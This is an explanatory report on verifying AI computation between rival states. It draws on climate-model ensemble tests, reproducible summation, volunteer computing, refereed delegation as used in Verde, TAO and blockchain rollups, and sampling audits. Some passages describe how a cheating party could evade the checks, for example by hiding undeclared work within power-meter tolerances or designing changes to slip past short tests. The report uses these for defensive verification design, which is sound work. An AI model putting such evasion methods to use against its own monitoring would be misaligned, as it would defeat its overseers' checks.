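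A later guide from UCAR recommends comparing surface temperatures at every step for 5 to 30 simulated days. In its examples, the test exposed an accidental change to greenhouse gas concentrations and a 15 percent increase in a setting that controls how the atmosphere mixes. It missed a deliberate change to the ocean component because the ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once a simulated day. By the first exchange, the temperature difference had already reached the level at which rounding differences stop growing.

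The growth test stopped being useful when NCAR introduced a new version of its atmosphere model. In that version, tiny changes grew beyond the test's tolerances within the first few steps, even when nothing was wrong.

### Comparing a new run with an ensemble

Baker, Hammerling and colleagues therefore measured how much correct runs differ after a full year. They ran 151 one-year simulations, called an ensemble, on a trusted machine. The simulations differed only in random changes of about 10<sup>-14</sup> to the starting temperatures. For each run, they averaged each of 120 atmospheric variables over the whole year and globe.

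Checking each variable separately could miss impossible combinations. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heavy rain with no clouds, where each value might be normal on its own. The test uses principal component analysis, which replaces the variables with combinations of them, called components, that are uncorrelated across the ensemble.

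To test a new machine or program version, a developer takes these steps:

1. Run the new version three times for one simulated year, with slightly different starting temperatures.
2. Compute the first 50 components for each run, and mark any that is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
3. Reject the new version if at least three components each have a mark in two or more of the three runs.

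The rule is designed to tolerate a few unusual values. A normally distributed component is more than two standard deviations from its average with probability r = 0.0455. The probability that this happens in at least two of three runs is

p = 3r<sup>2</sup>(1 − r) + r<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.006

If the 50 components are independent, at least three will do this in about 0.35 percent of tests. In simulations, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The calculated figure is lower partly because it treats each component's true spread as known, but the developers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs.

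The test accepted all five changes that should have been harmless, including switches to two other compilers. It rejected ten of the eleven changes that scientists expected to alter the climate. It missed the other, a 10 percent reduction in a setting that smooths small-scale motion. This setting mainly affects extremes such as heavy rain, which have little effect on yearly global averages.

The test also found real mistakes. When developers replaced CESM's sea-ice component with a version that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged, the new version failed the test with all three compilers, and the developers then found and corrected several errors. An early form of the test exposed a fault in the cloud code that appeared only on Mira, a supercomputer that stored the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the other machines.

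### Nine steps instead of a year

Milroy and colleagues shortened each run from a simulated year to nine time steps, or about five hours. They needed a larger ensemble of 350 runs to keep the false-positive rate near 0.5 percent, but each run took about one seventieth of the processor time. The short test averages each variable over the globe at a single moment, so it can detect effects that disappear in a yearly average.

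The short and long tests agreed on 25 changes to the atmosphere model and its computing setup. Milroy and colleagues then looked for cases where they disagreed. They made 30 runs for each change and calculated how often a test of three of them would fail:

| Change | Fails the one-year test | Fails the nine-step test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
| Weaker smoothing of small-scale motion | 33.0% | 100% |
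| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surfaces north of 57° reflect no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Soil drainage coefficient 10,000 times as high | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The nine-step test detected the weaker smoothing that the 2015 test had missed. It also detected the change to glacier ice, which affected only 0.36 percent of the model's cells. But it rejected the new random number generator, even though that change should not affect the climate.

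The short test missed the last two changes because neither has much effect on the air within five hours. The simulations begin on 1 January, when the far north gets almost no sunlight, so its reflectivity hardly matters at first. The extra drainage initially alters only deep layers of the soil and takes longer to affect the atmosphere. Milroy and colleagues designed both changes to get past the short test. With help from climate scientists and software engineers, they tried many others and found very few that the test missed.

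ACME, a US climate modelling project, documents another short test, based on the numerical errors that come from dividing time into steps. This test rejects a new version if even one variable differs at any step, at a 99.5 percent confidence level. The nine-step test is less likely to reject a version over a single odd result because it requires several components to fail in more than one run.

### Moving to new machines and GPUs

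The fused multiply-add, a processor feature that multiplies two numbers and adds a third with one rounding instead of two, has repeatedly caused failures when developers move CESM to new machines. On the University of Colorado's Summit supercomputer, CESM failed the nine-step test 77.2 percent of the time with this feature on and never with it off. Price-Broncucia and colleagues found the same pattern in another atmosphere model, MPAS-A, which failed 88.37 percent of tests on a new NCAR machine with the feature on and 0.10 percent with it off.

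The fused operation should be slightly more accurate because it rounds less. The ensemble test can only show that two setups differ, so a new setup that fails may be the better one. Nobody yet knows exactly how the fused operation changes the distribution of results. Two states comparing AI runs therefore have good reason to include such settings in the agreed specification, even if they look minor.

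Price-Broncucia and colleagues expect bit-identical results to become harder, and perhaps impossible, to obtain as climate models move to GPUs. They report that the ensemble test has recently caught errors that programmers introduced while rewriting CESM code for GPUs. They do not describe those errors, but they tested a similar mistake in MPAS-A on ordinary processors.

The original code set a minimum viscosity in the top three layers of the atmosphere. From the top down, the minimum was 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of a constant. The programmers rewrote the code to handle any number of layers, and then made a second version with a counting error, which gave 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Even the correct rewrite changed the bits. After six simulated hours, ordinary comparisons with the original barely distinguished the two versions, but the ensemble test did:

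| Version | Typical difference in horizontal wind | Fails the ensemble test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rewrite | 0.12430 | 0.22% |
| Rewrite with the counting error | 0.12436 | 100% |

This is strong evidence that a well-designed statistical test can find mistakes that a simple tolerance misses. But the developers have to adjust the test as the model changes. CESM's standard atmospheric output has grown from 108 usable variables to 275, and the test now needs 130 components to capture 95 percent of the variation. With the old limit of two standard deviations, the added components would raise the rate of accidental failures to over 4 percent of tests, by the formula above. Price-Broncucia and colleagues widened the limit to 2.24 standard deviations and increased the ensemble to 1,800 runs. Each run now lasts only seven steps, and testing a new version still takes three runs.

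The method also has trouble with lower precision, which programmers often use to make GPU code faster. When Price-Broncucia and colleagues tried to test MPAS-A in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding erased the tiny changes to the starting temperatures, so they could not produce independent runs, a problem they leave open. Lower precision may do little harm to the simulated climate. *Climate Modeling in Low Precision* reports negligible rounding error in a simple global atmosphere model that stored 12 binary digits after the leading one, compared with the usual 52.

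### Sums that do not depend on order

Programmers can avoid statistical tests for some calculations by making sums independent of the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 12.3, 0.046 and 0.046. Adding from left to right gives 12.3, because 12.346 rounds to 12.3 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.092, and adding that to 12.3 gives 12.392, which rounds to 12.4.

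In *An order-invariant real-to-integer conversion sum*, Hallberg and Adcroft (2014) convert the numbers to integers before adding them. Measured in thousandths, the example becomes 12,300 + 46 + 46 = 12,392 in any order, and the computer rounds only once, at the end, to 12.4. Quantities in a climate model can vary too widely for one integer to hold, so the method splits each number across several integers, like the columns of a long number. Each integer has spare room, so the computer can add many numbers before carrying from one integer to the next.

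Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020), in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, use floating-point numbers instead. Their method cuts every number at fixed places and adds the pieces in separate bins. With bins two decimal digits wide, the example looks like this:

| Number | Whole units | Hundredths | Ten-thousandths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.3 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.046 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
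| 0.046 | 0 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 120 |

To save memory, the method keeps only the highest bins that the largest number requires. If it keeps two here, the total is 12.38, which rounds to 12.4. The true sum is 12.392, so the method loses some accuracy, but it discards the same digits whatever order the numbers are added in. With the standard settings, it needs about nine floating-point operations and three simpler ones for each number, whereas an ordinary sum needs one addition per number.

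The 2,098-bit running total mentioned earlier discards nothing, because it has a bit for every power of two that a 64-bit floating-point number can contain, from 2<sup>-1074</sup> to 2<sup>1023</sup>. Products cover twice that range, and Yang and colleagues give the width for a sum of products as 4,288 bits.

Intel's mathematical library, oneMKL, offers a more limited guarantee called Conditional Numerical Reproducibility. According to Yang and colleagues, repeated runs give the same bits only if the program, the set of processor instructions and the number of threads (parallel streams of work) stay the same. Changing the number of threads divides a sum differently, and newer instructions can add more numbers at once. A user can make a new processor use the same instructions as an older one, but Intel warns that this can more than halve the speed.

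Climate models can use exact methods without slowing down much, because they need them only for the few sums that cover the whole globe, such as the total heat in the ocean. Most of their other calculations combine a cell with its neighbours in a fixed order. A language model's calculations, however, are mostly long sums. The matrix units that make AI chips fast also have a built-in way of adding, so a program that used these exact methods would have to do much of its arithmetic elsewhere on the chip. For two states with the same chips, Intel's approach of fixing the conditions is more practical.

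### Checking computers that nobody trusts

The projects closest to mutual checking use volunteers' home computers. Many of them run on BOINC, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, that divides scientific work into small tasks. A volunteer's computer may be faulty, and some volunteers submit false results to earn credit on public rankings. A project can therefore send the same task to two or more volunteers and accept a result only when enough of the results match. If too few match, the project's server sends out another copy of the task.

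Comparing copies of a task run on different computers works badly if honest computers give different answers. Taufer, Anderson and colleagues (2005) faced this problem with molecular simulations, which are chaotic like the weather. Results from different processors and operating systems could differ so much that no useful tolerance would accept all the honest ones. In *Homogeneous Redundancy*, they sorted computers into classes that give identical results. After the server sends a task to one computer, it sends the other copies only to computers in the same class, then compares the results exactly.

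A project has to choose how finely to sort computers into classes. Broad classes make it easy to find another volunteer, but may include machines whose results differ. Narrowing them reduces that risk but can make tasks wait longer. Either way, the project does the work at least twice, unless BOINC reduces the number of copies for computers with a good record.

### What carries over to AI models

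Homogeneous redundancy, which compares results only between equivalent machines, carries over to AI almost unchanged. This is consistent with the recent finding that different cards with the same model of AI chip can produce identical bits under fixed conditions. Rival states could define a class by chip model and software version and require results within it to match exactly.

The ensemble method also helps when states insist on different chips, since they can measure how much honest runs differ before choosing a limit. The ensemble has to include the kinds of variation they intend to accept. For the one-year climate test, Milroy and colleagues recommend combining runs from three compilers, because changing only the starting temperatures does not capture all the harmless differences. An ensemble for a language model would similarly include runs on each accepted chip, with different batch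 sizes and software versions.

Comparing results early also works for language models, and it is easier with them. Climate modellers compare the first few hours because they cannot stop small differences from growing. The token checks described earlier avoid this growth by always continuing from the provider's text.

Climate averages, however, are a poor guide to judging a single AI output. A climate scientist can accept two simulations that put a storm in different places, because the aim is to study the average climate. The log check is meant to get one particular answer. When the two possible words have nearly equal scores, an ensemble would only confirm that both answers are normal. A false-positive rate of 0.5 percent would also be awkward for a treaty, because a daily check would produce nearly two false alarms a year.

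The climate tests also assume that nobody is trying to cheat. Price-Broncucia and colleagues say it seems very difficult to make a change that leaves the global averages alone without deliberately designing it that way, but a cheating state would do that. The change to northern sunlight, for example, was chosen to matter after the first hours of 1 January, because the short test covered only those hours. A state that knew which logs the other side used for testing could similarly alter its model to behave differently only on other logs.

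Volunteer projects do expect some cheating, but the project's server decides which results to accept, and it can send the work to a third volunteer when two disagree. If State A and State B get different bits, there may be no third country that both trust to repeat the whole calculation, so they need a way to narrow the dispute to something small enough for both to check.

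## When two runs disagree, how is the faulty step found?

If two runs start with the same numbers and end with different ones, they must agree before some step and disagree after it. Refereed delegation finds such a step by comparing hashes of intermediate results. A referee then carries out that one step to see which party got it right. The referee doesn't need enough computing power to repeat the whole computation. The method identifies the correct result as long as one party is honest. It shows who made an error, but not whether the error was deliberate.

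### Searching by halves

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed the method in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) for a client who rents computing power from several providers and trusts none of them. The method treats a computation as a sequence of states, each containing everything the program needs to continue, such as the contents of its memory. Each party can send the hash of any state its run passed through.

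Suppose a computation has a million steps, and the parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one. The referee asks both for the hash of state 500,000. If the hashes match, the runs must part somewhere in the second half. If they differ, the runs part in the first half. The referee then halves the remaining range in the same way. If the runs part at step 617,284, the search goes like this:

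| Round | State compared | Hashes | Remaining range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | same | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | different | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | different | 500,000 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | same | 562,500 to 625,000 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | | | 617,283 to 617,284 |

Twenty rounds are enough for a million steps because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. A billion steps would need thirty. At the end, the parties agree on state 617,283 and disagree on state 617,284, so the referee carries out the step between them and rejects any result that doesn't match its own.

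A dishonest party can lie about hashes during the search, but this only changes which false step it ends up defending. After every round, the parties agree on the state at the start of the remaining range and disagree on the state at its end. Since the honest party's states are all correct, the search always ends with the dishonest party defending a false step from a correct state.

Canetti and colleagues also built Quin, a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Their longer paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round version for a class of calculations that parallel computers can do very quickly. *Refereed Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to questions about a model, and a single query to a reliable source exposes the lying prover.

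### Why a party cannot change its story

To carry out the disputed step, the referee needs its input numbers. A state may take up many gigabytes, but one step of an ordinary program uses only a few numbers from it. A party can use a Merkle tree (hash tree) to prove that those numbers belong to the state without sending the rest of it.

The party hashes each piece of data, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. For four pieces of data, A, B, C and D, with H as the hash formula, the tree is:

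```
left  = H(H(A), H(B))
right = H(H(C), H(D))
root  = H(left, right)
```

Suppose the party has sent the root and now has to reveal C. It sends C with H(D) and the left hash. The referee hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get the right hash, combines that with the left hash, and checks that the result equals the root. To pass off a different number as C, the party would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is not feasible. For a tree with 4,096 pieces, the proof needs 12 extra hashes, or 384 bytes with SHA-256, a common hash function. Doubling the number of pieces adds only one more hash.

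A party can also put the hashes of all its intermediate states into one tree and send the root before the search begins. Every later answer must then be consistent with that root, so a party that cheated cannot wait to see where the search is heading and then invent an error in a more convenient place.

### Verde: from a training run to one operation

Arun and colleagues built RepOps for Verde, a protocol that adapts refereed delegation to neural networks and relies on correct runs producing identical bits. Verde first finds the training step at which two runs diverge, then the operation within that step.

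Hashing the model after every training step would take too long. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash an 8-billion-weight Llama model and its optimizer state (extra data that the training method keeps for each weight) on an Apple computer. A million such hashes, one after another, would take 174 days. In Verde, each party therefore saves only a few checkpoints (copies of the model at chosen steps) during training. If the final results differ, the parties send the referee the hashes of all these checkpoints at once, which is quicker than searching by halves because there are so few. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Both parties then rerun the training between the last matching checkpoint and that one, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step.

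With 100 checkpoints at each level, a run of a million steps has one every 10,000 steps. The parties rerun 10,000 steps, then 100, and finally the one disputed step, which comes to 10,101 steps, or about 1 percent of the training. In general, with N checkpoints per level, the fraction they rerun is at most

1/N + 1/N<sup>2</sup> + 1/N<sup>3</sup> + ... = 1/(N − 1)

More checkpoints reduce this work but require more storage. For the 8-billion-weight model in 32-bit format, one copy of the weights takes up 32 gigabytes:

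| Checkpoints per level | Training to rerun | Storage, weights only | Storage with optimizer state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 gigabytes | 1.9 terabytes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 terabytes | 9.6 terabytes |

Arun and colleagues give rounded figures of under 6 percent and a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints, and under 1.1 percent and a few terabytes for 100. Their storage figures count only the weights. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimizer state, which is twice as large as the weights, so the last column is more realistic.

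Once the referee knows which training step is disputed, it could rerun that step itself, but only on a machine large enough to train the model. Verde instead uses the model's computation graph, a list of all the operations in a step and the connections between them. Each party reruns the step and writes a short record for every operation. Each record contains the operation's name, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and hashes of those inputs and outputs.

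These records also link the two stages of the search. The hash that a party sends for a checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree built from the records of the step that produced that checkpoint, so the referee can check that the records match what the party committed to earlier.

The referee then finds the first operation whose two records differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

| What differs | How the referee decides |
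| --- | --- |
| The operation or its connections | It consults the agreed specification. |
| An input from the starting checkpoint | It asks both parties for a Merkle proof, which only the honest one can give. |
| An input from an earlier operation | It looks at that operation's record, on which the parties agree. |
| An output | It carries out the operation. |

Arun and colleagues treat the two kinds of input as one case, so they count three cases in total. The referee has to calculate something only when the parties dispute an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The largest operation in most language models compares tokens with each other in the attention layer, and the parties can split it into parts that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

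The Verde paper implements the dispute protocol, but its benchmarks measure the speed of RepOps and do not include a complete dispute over a large training run.

The daily log check is much easier. The weights never change, so the states only need to find the first token whose record differs, and then the faulty operation within the pass that produced that token. The models that Yao and colleagues tested have 1,000 to 5,000 operations. At 32 bytes per hash, 5,000 hashes come to 160 kilobytes, so the states could exchange all of them in one message.

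### Searching when the bits differ

An exact search is useless if the two parties' chips round differently, because it would stop at the first harmless rounding difference. Yao and colleagues solve this in TAO by using their measured error limits to guide the search as well as to judge the last operation:

1. The provider divides the model's operations into several consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
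2. The challenger runs the slices and compares its outputs with the provider's.
3. The challenger picks the first slice whose outputs differ by more than the measured limits. By doing so, it accepts all earlier slices and the provider's inputs to this one.
4. The provider divides that slice again, and the process continues until only one operation is left.

The challenger compares two sets of outputs by sorting the differences by size and checking them at many points, including the median and the maximum. For example, if chips that run an operation correctly never produce a median difference above 0.00001, a median of 0.00002 would fail even if the largest difference was normal. This makes it harder to cheat by spreading a small change over many numbers.

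In tests with BERT-large, a small language model, the search took about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about 3 rounds with twelve or more. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so it cannot avoid losing by refusing to answer.

The last operation is harder to judge in TAO than in Verde. If the provider's result is outside the theoretical limit for rounding errors, a calculation is enough to prove it wrong. If it exceeds only the tighter measured limit, a committee has to repeat the operation and vote, and most of its members have to be honest. Two rival states might never agree on a committee, and would then have to rely on the theoretical limits, which some of the simulated attacks got past. This is a strong reason to choose hardware and software that allow an exact search.

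### Experience with blockchains

The main practical use of refereed delegation is in blockchains. In a blockchain such as Ethereum, many computers keep the same ledger by each repeating the same calculations, which takes a lot of computing power. An optimistic rollup does the calculations elsewhere and posts only the result on Ethereum. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set time, usually about a week. If there is a challenge, the parties narrow their dispute to one step, and a program on Ethereum acts as referee. Arun and colleagues trace several such systems, including Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism, to the work of Canetti and colleagues. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the three leading rollups secured over $30 billion in February 2025.

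In Arbitrum's first protocol, a party willing to lose its deposits could delay the result by opening one challenge after another, a weakness that matters for treaties too. Arbitrum therefore let only approved parties take part. The Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP* proposes adopting a new protocol, BoLD, which limits the delay to two periods of about 6.4 days each, plus two days for human review and a little computing time. All parties that defend the same result count as one side, so any honest party can join or take over. The search narrows a dispute to a block of transactions, then to a range of instructions, and then to one instruction.

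BoLD also makes attacks expensive. Posting a result requires a deposit of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency), and challenges require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether at different levels. A party that defends a false result loses its deposits. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* reports that Arbitrum has since put BoLD into service.

The recent incidents that operators have published involve flaws in the referee rather than cheating caught during a dispute. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) describes flaws in a backup system for settling disputes, which an audit found in January 2026. In April, Celo (2026), a blockchain that uses some of the same software, fixed two flaws. In one, the software unpacked data differently from the written specification, so an attacker could have made valid proofs fail. In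 the other, the software started from zero instead of the result the parties had agreed on, which a malicious party could have exploited.

Few people try to cheat, perhaps because deposits are high. Blockchains therefore provide little evidence of how the method performs against a determined opponent, though they do provide good evidence that it can run on a large scale. Their operators do not fully trust the method. Optimism says that it assumes its dispute software contains bugs and keeps ways to override that software. BoLD's two-day review period lets a security council step in if the program that judges the last step has a serious bug.

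*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that rollups also depend on at least one honest and diligent party checking the results and being ready to start a dispute. This isn't a problem for the daily log check, because both states run the model every day anyway.

### Would the guarantee hold between states?

Refereed delegation requires at least one honest party. Each state knows whether it is honest, so an honest state can join without trusting the other. If its machines work properly, it cannot lose a dispute, whatever the other state does.

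Other countries have less assurance, because they don't know whether either state is honest. Arun and colleagues note that if all parties are dishonest, the referee still accepts one of the wrong results. The same can happen by accident. Suppose State A's run goes wrong at operation 400 and State B's at operation 700. The search leads to operation 400, State A loses, and the referee accepts State B's result, which is also wrong. To prevent this, State A can correct operation 400 and rerun the rest, and the states can compare hashes again. The new search leads to operation 700. The states should accept a result only when their records match all the way through.

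The agreed specification must also allow only one correct result for every step. If it leaves out a rounding rule, the referee cannot decide which result is correct, but the search has found the gap and the states can add the rule. Celo's first flaw shows that software can also differ from its written specification, so an agreement should state which of the two takes precedence.

Rivals may not have to find a referee, which looks like the hardest condition for them to meet. Arun and colleagues point out that the parties can split a disputed operation into smaller ones and continue the search. Suppose two states using H100 chips dispute a matrix multiplication in which each output is a sum of 4,096 products. They first find an output number that differs. The H100's matrix unit adds 16 products at a time, so if the kernel does not split the sum, it computes this number in 256 additions to a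 running total. The chip does not output the running totals, but software that imitates it, such as Cankaya's emulator, can compute them. The states exchange all 256 totals and find the first one that differs. They now disagree about a calculation with only 33 inputs: the previous running total, 16 weights, and the 16 numbers that the chip multiplies by those weights.

The states could publish these 33 numbers and rerun the calculation in public. Anyone could work out the answer on paper from the chip's rounding rules, or buy an H100 and run it. Nvidia does not publish those rules, so a state that disputed the measured rules would have to accept a test on real chips, preferably ones bought by several countries. This seems better than appointing a referee, since neither state has to trust a particular laboratory or government. It also reveals very little of a secret model, only 16 of its 8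 billion weights. The agreement should still limit the number of disputes, so that neither state can collect weights by raising false ones.

A public rerun can settle a disagreement only if the computation has one exact answer. If the states accept small differences, both results may be within the tolerance, and the rerun does not show which one to use.

### Telling a fault from a lie

Suppose State A reported "consistent", the correct answer was "inconsistent", and the search has found the operation where State A went wrong. A faulty chip, a defect in the software or deliberate cheating could each have caused the error. In all three cases the states see the same thing, a wrong number at one operation. Repeating the operation gives some clues:

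| Cause | Repeat on the same chip | Repeat on other chips, same software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip that always fails | error returns | no error |
| Chip that occasionally fails | error may not return | no error |
| Software defect | error usually returns | error usually returns |
| False report | no error | no error |

A software defect is the easiest cause for State B to check, because it can run an exact copy of State A's software on its own chips. If State B gets the same wrong number, the software is the cause. This does not prove that State A is innocent, since someone may have planted the defect. But the search has already led to one kernel, so experts from both states have only a small piece of code to examine. Whatever the motive, the states should replace the software and recheck every earlier day on which State A used it.

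If both states run identical software, an ordinary bug gives both the same wrong answer and causes no mismatch. A mismatch caused by software therefore suggests that the versions differ or that the result depends on something the specification leaves out, such as the order in which cores finish.

An occasional chip fault is much harder to tell from a false report, since the rarest of ByteDance's faults appeared only about once in a hundred million attempts. Finding the exact operation makes such faults easier to test for, because the states can repeat that operation alone instead of the whole model. If it takes a tenth of a millisecond, they can repeat it a hundred million times in less than three hours. A chip with that failure rate would have about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once during the test. State A would have to keep a record of which chip did which work and let State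 B watch the test.

If the chip never fails again, the states can consider how likely the excuse is. At ByteDance's average rate, a log check that uses eight chips for six minutes a day would have one such fault in roughly 6,500 years. A state with a bad chip would have faults more often, but it could hand over the chip. But a company with 100,000 GPUs would expect about one fault a day. An agreement covering that much work would have to allow for some unexplained errors, and a cheat could try to pass off its violations as such errors.

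An error that causes a clear violation to be labelled "consistent" also deserves more suspicion than one that changes the last digit of a probability, especially if State A's errors always favour State A.

For a small task like the log check, the states can largely avoid this problem by checking for chip faults before they exchange hashes. Each state runs the model on two separate sets of chips and sends its hash to the other only if the two results match. If an occasional fault makes them differ, the state runs the model again, having committed to nothing. A wrong result could get through by accident only if two different chips made exactly the same error, so neither state can plausibly blame a single bad chip. This doubles the computation, but the task needs very little.

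The treaty also needs a rule for errors that nobody can explain. On blockchains, the losing party forfeits its deposit whether it lied or had a faulty machine. States could adopt a milder version in which every lost dispute gives the other side one extra inspection of the facility. Honest states would rarely have to accept these inspections, but a state that lost a dispute because it cheated would have to admit inspectors to the site it was trying to hide. States could then save formal accusations for repeated errors or for a refusal by State A to hand over its software or chips.

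## How much must be rerun, and do mathematical proofs cost less?

A verifier can check a large amount of AI work by rerunning a small random sample of it. The size of the sample depends on what fraction of false records the verifier wants to catch, and hardly at all on how much work the prover did. Mathematical proofs take longer than reruns. In 2026, the fastest systems typically needed tens of times as long to prove a run as to do it. However, some of them let a verifier check a secret model without holding it.

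### How many records to check

The two states can rerun every log check because there is only one a day. Suppose the treaty also covers a data centre in State A that answers millions of requests a day. State A keeps a record of each request and commits to the records. State B then picks k requests at random and reruns them.

Let p be the fraction of records that are false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

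P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

In Cankaya's example, 0.1 percent of the records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks. The probability that every check misses the false records is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches at least one with probability 0.96. If only 0.01 percent of the records are false, the verifier needs 32,000 checks for the same probability.

The total number of records does not appear in the formula because, if the fraction of false records is the same, a record drawn from ten billion is as likely to be false as one drawn from ten million. For the same reason, a large country does not need a larger opinion poll than a small one. But if 0.1 percent of ten billion records are false, there are ten million false records. If a treaty has to prevent a fixed number of violations, whatever their share of the total, the number of checks grows with the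 workload.

The checks also have to be independent. Cankaya's 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, and State A could concentrate its false records in a few batches. If 0.1 percent of batches were entirely false, 50 random batches would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one. State B should therefore draw each of its 3,200 requests from a different batch. On real chips it would have to fill the rest of each batch with dummy text, but an emulator could in principle compute the chosen request alone.

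### A prover that fears detection

Whether a 96 percent chance of detection is enough depends on how the prover weighs the risk. Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which cheats when it is unlikely to be caught and otherwise follows the rules. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell described this model in 2010.

Suppose State A gains G by cheating and loses L if State B catches it. If P is the probability of detection, State A can expect a net loss from cheating when P × L is greater than G. If L is ten times G, P only needs to be just above 10 percent, which State B can achieve with 106 checks when 0.1 percent of records are false. If State A cheats every day and State B makes this many checks each day, the probability that State B catches it within 30 days is about 96 percent.

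This reasoning assumes that being caught is costly, so a state with a plausible excuse for a mismatch is harder to deter.

### What the reruns cost

A language model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active weight and each token. Active weights are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in a mixture of experts is only some of them. Cankaya uses this rule to estimate the cost of a daily audit on ordinary server processors:

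| | Typical requests | Demanding case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active weights | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Requests checked per day | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per request | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Total operations | 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Operations per second | 44 trillion | 7,400 trillion |
| Processors, before emulation | about 3 | about 275 |

The typical length comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. The processor is a 192-core AMD chip with a peak speed of 27 trillion operations per second. Cankaya assumes it sustains 60 percent of that speed, but the figure of 275 processors is correct only at full speed. At 60 percent, the demanding case needs about 457.

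Imitating a GPU's rounding would multiply these numbers by at least ten, which gives 30 to about 4,600 processors. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text, so the estimate for 100,000 tokens is probably too low.

Even so, the audit is small compared with the work it covers. OpenRouter handles about two trillion tokens a day. Before the emulation overhead, the typical audit takes about 0.001 percent of the computation behind that traffic, and the demanding one about 0.16 percent. If State B had the same chips as State A, it would not need emulation. The typical audit would then need about a seventh of the peak 16-bit speed of one A100, although a model this large needs several chips to hold its weights.

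### Why checking is faster than generating

Because a model generates text one token at a time, the chip has to read the active weights from memory for every new token. A verifier already has the finished text, so it can process thousands of tokens in one pass, reading each weight once for all of them.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, timed both tasks with a model of 32 billion weights. Reading about 4,096 tokens took 1.30 seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per token. Generating each new token took 37.4 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long. Servers narrow this gap by generating text for many requests together. With a similar model, Solberg's software produced 26.6 tokens per second for one request and 412 for a batch of 32. Batching probably helps explain why the previously mentioned estimates of the verifier's advantage range from three to a hundred times.

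The tests of vLLM and SGLang showed, however, that processing a whole text at once often gives different bits from generating it token by token. An exact check therefore needs kernels that give the same bits in both modes, or an emulator that adds the numbers in the order used for generation.

### What a sample misses

Random checks almost never find a single decisive falsehood. OpenRouter's daily traffic amounts to about 333 million requests of typical length. If State A falsified one of them, 3,200 random checks would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The states should therefore rerun every output that matters on its own, such as the daily verdict on the logs, and sample the rest.

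Sampling also cannot find work that State A never declared, because there is no record of it to sample. A power meter can help, but Kimpson and colleagues show why it can still miss a lot of undeclared work. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A verifier who sees only the total energy has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work runs at the lower one, each declared operation leaves 1.09 picojoules spare, enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

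Hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work takes 42 percent of the chip's time. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, the chip can use the remaining 58 percent to do 1.16 times the work it could do in the whole period at 16 bits. This is the worst-case figure mentioned earlier, an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the cheat at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

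Reruns let the verifier measure how much energy the declared work should have used, which helps lower the limit, to 0.059 in the most restricted case. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter in a laboratory, so an external meter on a whole data centre may do worse. Neither meters nor reruns reveal a data centre that the verifier does not know about.

### How a proof replaces a rerun

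Freivalds's check, a method from the 1970s, illustrates how someone can check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose State A claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. State B picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22     r =  1
    3 4         7 8         43 50         10

B × r       = (65, 87)
A × (B × r) = (239, 543)
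C × r       = (239, 543)
```

If State A had claimed 23 instead of 22, the last line would begin with 249. With numbers drawn from a large range, an error almost never cancels out. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full calculation.

Proof systems for AI models extend this idea to whole computations. The prover commits to the intermediate numbers and then answers random tests that check whether those numbers are consistent. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the answers so they reveal nothing about the weights.

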